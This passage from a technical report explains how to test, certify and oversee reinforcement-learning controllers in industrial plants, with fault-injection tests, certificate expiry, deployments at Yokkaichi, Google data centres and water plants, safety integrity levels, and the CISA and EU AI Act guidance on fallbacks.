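Jang and colleagues report no test of their one-cycle switch to the fallback. A test should count detection time and dead time as well as that cycle. The plan below uses the earlier moisture limit of 1.5 points and a one-minute control cycle.

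| Fault | How to create it | What to measure | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Freeze the moisture reading; in a second test, shift it by one point | Detection time, and true moisture from another instrument | True moisture stays within 1.5 points of target |
| Frozen output | Hold the learned controller's last action during a disturbance | Time until the fallback takes over | Takeover while the plant is still recoverable |
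| Late computation | Delay the answer by one, two and five cycles | The command sent to the valve in each cycle | The fallback acts in the first missed cycle, and the system discards the late answer |
| Infeasible MPC | In the twin, start the MPC 1.8 points off target | Time to a usable action, and the size and length of the violation | A softened MPC or the PID loop acts within one cycle and brings moisture back within a preset time |
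| Worst state | Force a switch at the monitor's threshold during the fastest drift in the contract | Peak moisture deviation | The peak stays within 1.5 points |
| Repeated switching | Add noise near the threshold and return control as early as the rules allow | Number of switches and size of successive peaks | The peaks shrink, and the fallback completes its minimum stay each time |

A frozen output is hard to detect because a constant action is normal on a steady plant. The learned controller can send a counter that increases every cycle, and the monitor can switch to the fallback when the counter stops. But the counter may keep running while the action stays frozen, so engineers should test that case separately.

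The one-point sensor shift will reveal any fallback that depends on the same moisture sensor. In calm conditions, the resulting one-point error may stay within the 1.5-point limit, so engineers should repeat the test during a disturbance.

Engineers should first run all six tests on the twin, connected to the actual control hardware so that computing delays are real. They can use the twin to search for the worst combination of drift, valve position and switching time. They should then repeat milder versions of the tests on the plant, with an operator ready to intervene and the safety shutdown in service. The plant tests are needed because a switch that works in simulation can fail on real equipment, as happened with Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot after faults were injected.

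One successful switch to the fallback is weak evidence that the switch is reliable. If engineers trigger a fault at random times and the switch works in all ten trials, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails at most 26% of the time. With 59 trials and no failures, that bound drops to 5%. After the tests, engineers must remove every artificial signal and temporary bypass. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, lists bypasses of safety processes among the risks of AI in such systems.

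### When a certificate expires

A certificate should name the versions of the controller, twin, contract, fallback and monitor it is based on. Zheng and colleagues recommend that specifications for learned components change with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. The table shows which evidence each change affects.

| Change | What no longer holds | What engineers must repeat |
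|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The test results describe a different controller | Simulated approval, staged commissioning and switch tests |
| New equipment, such as a steam valve | The twin and recoverable region describe the old plant | Step tests, twin validation, simulated approval, commissioning and switch tests |
| New feedstock | The contract's conditions or their frequencies | Twin validation for that feedstock, then new or reweighted runs |
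| Altered limits | The definition of a failed run and the recoverable region | Scoring of stored runs, and switch tests |
| Retuned fallback or monitor | The evidence that the switch works | Fallback and switch tests |
| Updated twin | The simulated failure rates | Twin validation and simulated approval |

The last row is easy to overlook because nothing on the plant has changed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, likewise calls for recalibration whenever the model used for evaluation changes. A changed limit may take less work to handle. If engineers saved the full moisture record of every simulated run, they can score the runs again with a limit of 1.2 points instead of 1.5. They need new runs only if the controller receives the limit as an input, because it may then act differently.

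Some changes, such as gradual wear in a valve, have no obvious date. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which concerns large research facilities, scores each observed state by the negative logarithm of the probability that the twin gave it. The facility sets a limit for this score when it commissions the twin. If the twin predicts moisture with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, an error of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score and an error of 0.4 adds 8. A single high score may be a sensor fault. Persistently high scores mean that the twin no longer describes the plant, so the certificate should expire. A fixed expiry date would catch slow changes that this check misses.

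After expiry, the fallback runs the plant until engineers have renewed the evidence. Retraining is an exception, because the old version can keep its approval while engineers test the new one, if nothing else has changed.

Frequent retraining creates many chances of a false approval. Tangri and Calliess divide a fixed total error probability over an unlimited series of tests. In their simplest method, the first test gets half the total, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. With a total of 5%, a direct test of a 5% failure limit requires 72 clean runs for the first controller version and 151 for the tenth. Their improved method transfers a successful test's share to later tests. If the first nine versions pass, the tenth needs only 70 clean runs.

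## Industrial use and functional safety rules

Companies already use learned controllers to run distillation columns, cooling systems and water treatment. Most public accounts come from the vendor or the plant's owner, so the savings and safety records in them are company claims.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented case is a column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A reinforcement-learning policy directly controls two of its valves to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, the control-system maker that supplied the policy, and JSR, the plant's owner, reported that the policy ran the column for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022 and that all the product met its specification (Yokogawa, 2022).

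Before the test, operators spent six months reviewing the policy's proposals and manually entering the ones they accepted, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global. The engineers retrained the policy if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Retraining resembles abstaining, except that abstaining would have meant gathering more evidence about the same policy.

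The fallback is manual control rather than PID or MPC, which had both failed to automate the two valves. Operators had been adjusting them about every 15 minutes. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff explain that they can stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system, where operators set these valves by hand. During the 35 days, nervous operators phoned several times to ask whether they should stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The policy also works within rule-based limits, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed in service.

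Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, now owned by ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the policy after almost a year of further operation. By 2026 the column had been under AI control for more than four years. ENEOS Materials reports that the column has had no model-related problems in that time and uses about 40% less steam than under manual control. That figure does not measure the policy against a well-tuned PID controller or MPC on a loop that either could handle.

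The 35 days correspond to 105 eight-hour runs. If these were independent and none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.8%, which would satisfy a 5% limit. But the runs all took place in one winter, and the companies' accounts do not define a failed run. Four years of operation is about 4,380 runs, which would bring the bound below 0.1% if the policy stayed the same and nobody overlooked a failure.

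A manual fallback can become less reliable when the learned controller works well for a long time. In their joint guidance on AI in industrial systems, CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. An operator who takes over for an eight-hour shift has to make 32 adjustments if one is needed every 15 minutes. The plant could schedule occasional manual shifts to keep operators in practice and to check that the fallback still works.

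### Cooling Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Google built for Google's own data centres. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. It discards actions it has low confidence in, then chooses the one that should use the least energy within the safety constraints. The program runs in the cloud, and a local control system checks each action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

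If the AI breaks a constraint, the cooling system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, which smoothly transfers control to on-site rules and heuristics. Because these rules run locally, they can still work if the connection to the cloud fails.

Google's system abstains during operation when it discards low-confidence actions, but Gamble and Gao do not describe a formal option to abstain when engineers decide whether to approve the whole system. They report average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier, and attribute the improvement to more data. Google kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

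### Gas, refining and water

In Yokogawa's newer project, several cooperating policies control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the system uses 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. The companies were still evaluating the system when they announced it.

The refiner ENEOS and the software company Preferred Networks have automated two units at the Kawasaki refinery. The first extracts butadiene and has run under AI control since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). The second distils crude oil. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) states that its AI system monitors 24 key variables but does not specify whether the system uses reinforcement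 learning. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as in regular AI operation.

In Drayton Valley, a Canadian town of about 8,000 people, a reinforcement-learning system adjusts the chemicals added to drinking water and how often the filters are washed, according to The Logic's *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports savings of 13% in chemicals and 15% in the water wasted during filter washing. RL Core, the developer, says in *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* that the system changes only set points, within limits that operators manage.

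| Site | What the AI controls | Time in service | Operator override | Fallback | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | two valves, directly | since 2022 | can stop the AI | manual valve control | Yokogawa, Control Global |
| Google data centres | cooling equipment, directly | nine months by mid-2018 | can leave AI control at any time | on-site rules | Gamble and Gao |
| Fadhili gas plant | acid gas removal, directly | announced October 2025 | not stated | not stated | Yokogawa |
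| Kawasaki crude oil unit | 13 valves | since January 2024 | not stated | not stated | Preferred Networks |
| Drayton Valley water plant | dosing set points | pilot, with results from 2025 | manages the limits | not stated | RL Core, Alberta Municipalities |

None of these accounts mentions a formal abstain answer at approval. Where the fallback is "not stated", the plant may still have one. Yokogawa notes that the Fadhili policies use the safety functions of the existing control system, but a safety function that stops the process cannot replace a fallback controller that can keep it running.

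*Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behavior cloning* (2025), from the University of Almería and Imperial College London, also reports an industrial test. Its learned controller regulates the acidity of an open photobioreactor, a vessel for growing organisms with light. The researchers believe the test is the first industrial validation of reinforcement learning in a bioprocess.

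RL Core's latest product, launched in 2026, keeps learning while it runs. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, the company's founders say operators can always take manual control because they have information the software lacks, such as that a football match will soon raise demand. The founders name pulp and paper as a possible future market, but a paper mill would have to freeze each version of the software before certifying it.

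### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industries. Both start from a hazard, such as excessive steam pressure in a dryer. Engineers estimate how often the hazard would arise without the shutdown system and decide how often they can tolerate an accident. The ratio of these two frequencies determines how reliable the safety function must be.

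Suppose pressure would rise dangerously once in ten years, and the plant can tolerate one accident in 2,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail at most 0.5% of the times the plant needs it (0.0005/0.1). The standards call each of these times a demand, and they group the required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Demand at most once a year: average probability of failing on demand | More frequent demand: dangerous failures per hour |
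|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The function in the example needs SIL 2. Besides setting a reliability target for each level, the standards require measures against design errors, such as independent reviews and controlled changes. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

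### Why a 5% failure limit is not SIL 1

A 5% failure limit measures something different from the SIL 1 figure, even though 5% falls within the SIL 1 range. The limit is the share of runs in which the learned controller fails, while the SIL 1 figure is the share of emergencies in which the shutdown function fails to respond. A controller failure may cause the emergency, so the controller cannot also count as the protection against it.

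Engineers need to know how long a run lasts to compare the 5% failure limit with an hourly rate. A paper machine that runs all year completes 1,095 eight-hour runs. If conditions match the contract, a controller that just meets the limit fails in about 55 of them, or about once every 160 hours. The simulated chemical plant has 48-hour runs, so the same limit means about nine failed runs a year.

Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system, not built to the safety standard, fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. One failure in 160 hours is 625 times as frequent. But most failed runs on a paper machine would only spoil paper. If one in a hundred led to a demand on the shutdown system, there would be about 0.55 demands a year, still about six times the standard's figure. Jang and colleagues' safety score does not distinguish dangerous failures from those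 that only leave the paper wet, so this fraction cannot be obtained from their certificate.

Direct testing could hardly close the gap. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller causes fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a dangerous failure. Four years without one, as claimed at Yokkaichi, show with the same confidence only that dangerous failures happen less than about once every 16 months. A fast simulator could cover 300,000 hours, but the results would not account for any broken sensor, stuck valve or wiring fault that the simulator does not model.

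Engineers assess a shutdown function differently. It usually has one simple task, such as closing the steam valve above a set pressure. They calculate its reliability from the failure records of its parts and how often technicians test it. A learned controller with a much better certificate would still need the shutdown function, which has to work when the controller has failed.

### International guidance on AI in safety systems

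The 2024 ISO and IEC technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, offers guidance but sets no requirements. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report covers ways to detect when a system should switch away from AI, and supervision functions that keep the AI's behaviour within safe limits. It also warns that continuous learning undermines earlier testing, because the system's behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested. This warning applies directly to water-treatment software that learns while it runs.

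The new TS 22440 series is meant to add requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, lists three uses that Part 1 will cover: AI inside a safety function, AI used to design a safety function, and conventional safety functions that protect a system controlled by AI. A plant with a learned controller and a separate shutdown system falls under the third use. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

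CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary, but its advice on fallbacks is more specific:

- Any process that uses AI should be able to return to traditional automation or manual control.
- Operators should set thresholds for leaving AI control, for example when its outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements.
- Plants should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.
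- Incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI system.

The Yokkaichi column meets the first recommendation through manual control. The third is harder to reconcile with a policy that moves valves by itself, and on a fast loop nobody could approve every action. The agencies suggest adding points where people intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or a change in the plant's state. They also want buyers to negotiate contracts that let the operator disable AI features and to ask whether the product can work without a continuous connection to the vendor.

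### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, treats some AI safety components as high-risk, including those used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. People must be able to override a high-risk system and stop it in a safe state. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make such a system robust but does not require a PID or MPC fallback. But stopping the AI on a continuous process is safe only if something else can run the plant or shut it down.

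The high-risk duties for these systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as water and gas supply, and the later one to AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, such as some pressure equipment.

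It is less clear whether an ordinary process controller counts as a safety component. The 2024 text includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a learned controller that doses drinking water. But its explanatory notes describe safety components of infrastructure as protective systems that the infrastructure does not need to function, and a water plant cannot function without dosing. A controller for a paper mill's moisture loop is not on the list of infrastructure uses, but lawyers would still have to check whether it is part of a regulated product.

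### How far to rely on the shutdown system

Supporters of early deployment argue that the independent shutdown system already protects people, so a learned controller needs only modest evidence. Plants rely on the same protection when they accept new PID settings or manual control by inexperienced operators. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, says the AI at Yokkaichi was "never the only safety barrier". A false approval also does less harm if the worst likely result is spoiled product. In the earlier example, lowering the loss from a false approval from 100 to 20 raises the highest acceptable chance that the controller is unsafe from 1% to 5%.

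This argument assumes that the learned controller rarely triggers the shutdown system. If technicians test the shutdown function from the example once a year, and it fails unnoticed once in 100 years on average, its average probability of failing on demand is about 0.5%. An accident happens if a demand arrives between a failure of the function and the next test. The table shows how more frequent demands raise the accident rate.

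| Demands per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,100 years |
| 1 | 270 years |
| 5 | 125 years |
| 55 | 102 years |

Going from one demand in ten years to one a year makes accidents almost eight times as frequent. Beyond a few demands a year, the accident rate levels off near one in 100 years, because accidents can't be more frequent than failures of the shutdown function. Multiplying 55 demands a year by 0.5% would wrongly predict an accident about every four years.

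The calculation assumes that demands do not affect the equipment. A real shutdown can reveal a sticking valve before the annual test does, but frequent shutdowns wear out valves, and restarting a plant can be dangerous. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. A crew that has lost several days of production to shutdowns may also be tempted to bypass the system.

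A learned controller can also create hazards that the shutdown system was never designed for. The shutdown system's designers considered the failures of conventional controllers and common operator mistakes. The Yokkaichi policy sometimes moves the valves in ways that plant staff say humans would never think of. These moves may save steam, but they could also bring the column into a dangerous state that no existing shutdown function detects. Engineers should therefore repeat the hazard analysis for the learned controller before relying on the old shutdown system.

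The independent system justifies weaker evidence about product quality, but not about how often the controller will cause a demand. The deployment contract should set a separate limit on such demands. Suppose 5% of runs fail, one failed run in a hundred is dangerous, and the run-time monitor and fallback catch nine dangerous failures out of ten. The controller then adds

1,095 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.055 demands a year.

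Together with the original 0.1, this shortens the average time between accidents from about 2,100 to 1,400 years. The plant would have to either decide that the savings justify the higher accident rate or strengthen its protection to offset it.

Under IEC 61511, engineers can assume that protection by an ordinary control system catches at most nine out of ten failures, and only if that protection is independent of whatever caused the failure. The assumption does not cover faults in a sensor that the learned controller shares with the monitor and the fallback.

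Once the controller is running, the plant can compare actual demands with the estimate. If the true total is 0.155 demands a year, the chance of two or more in one year is about 1%. Two demands in a year would be a good reason to return to the fallback and review the approval, even if nobody was hurt and the shutdown system worked both times.
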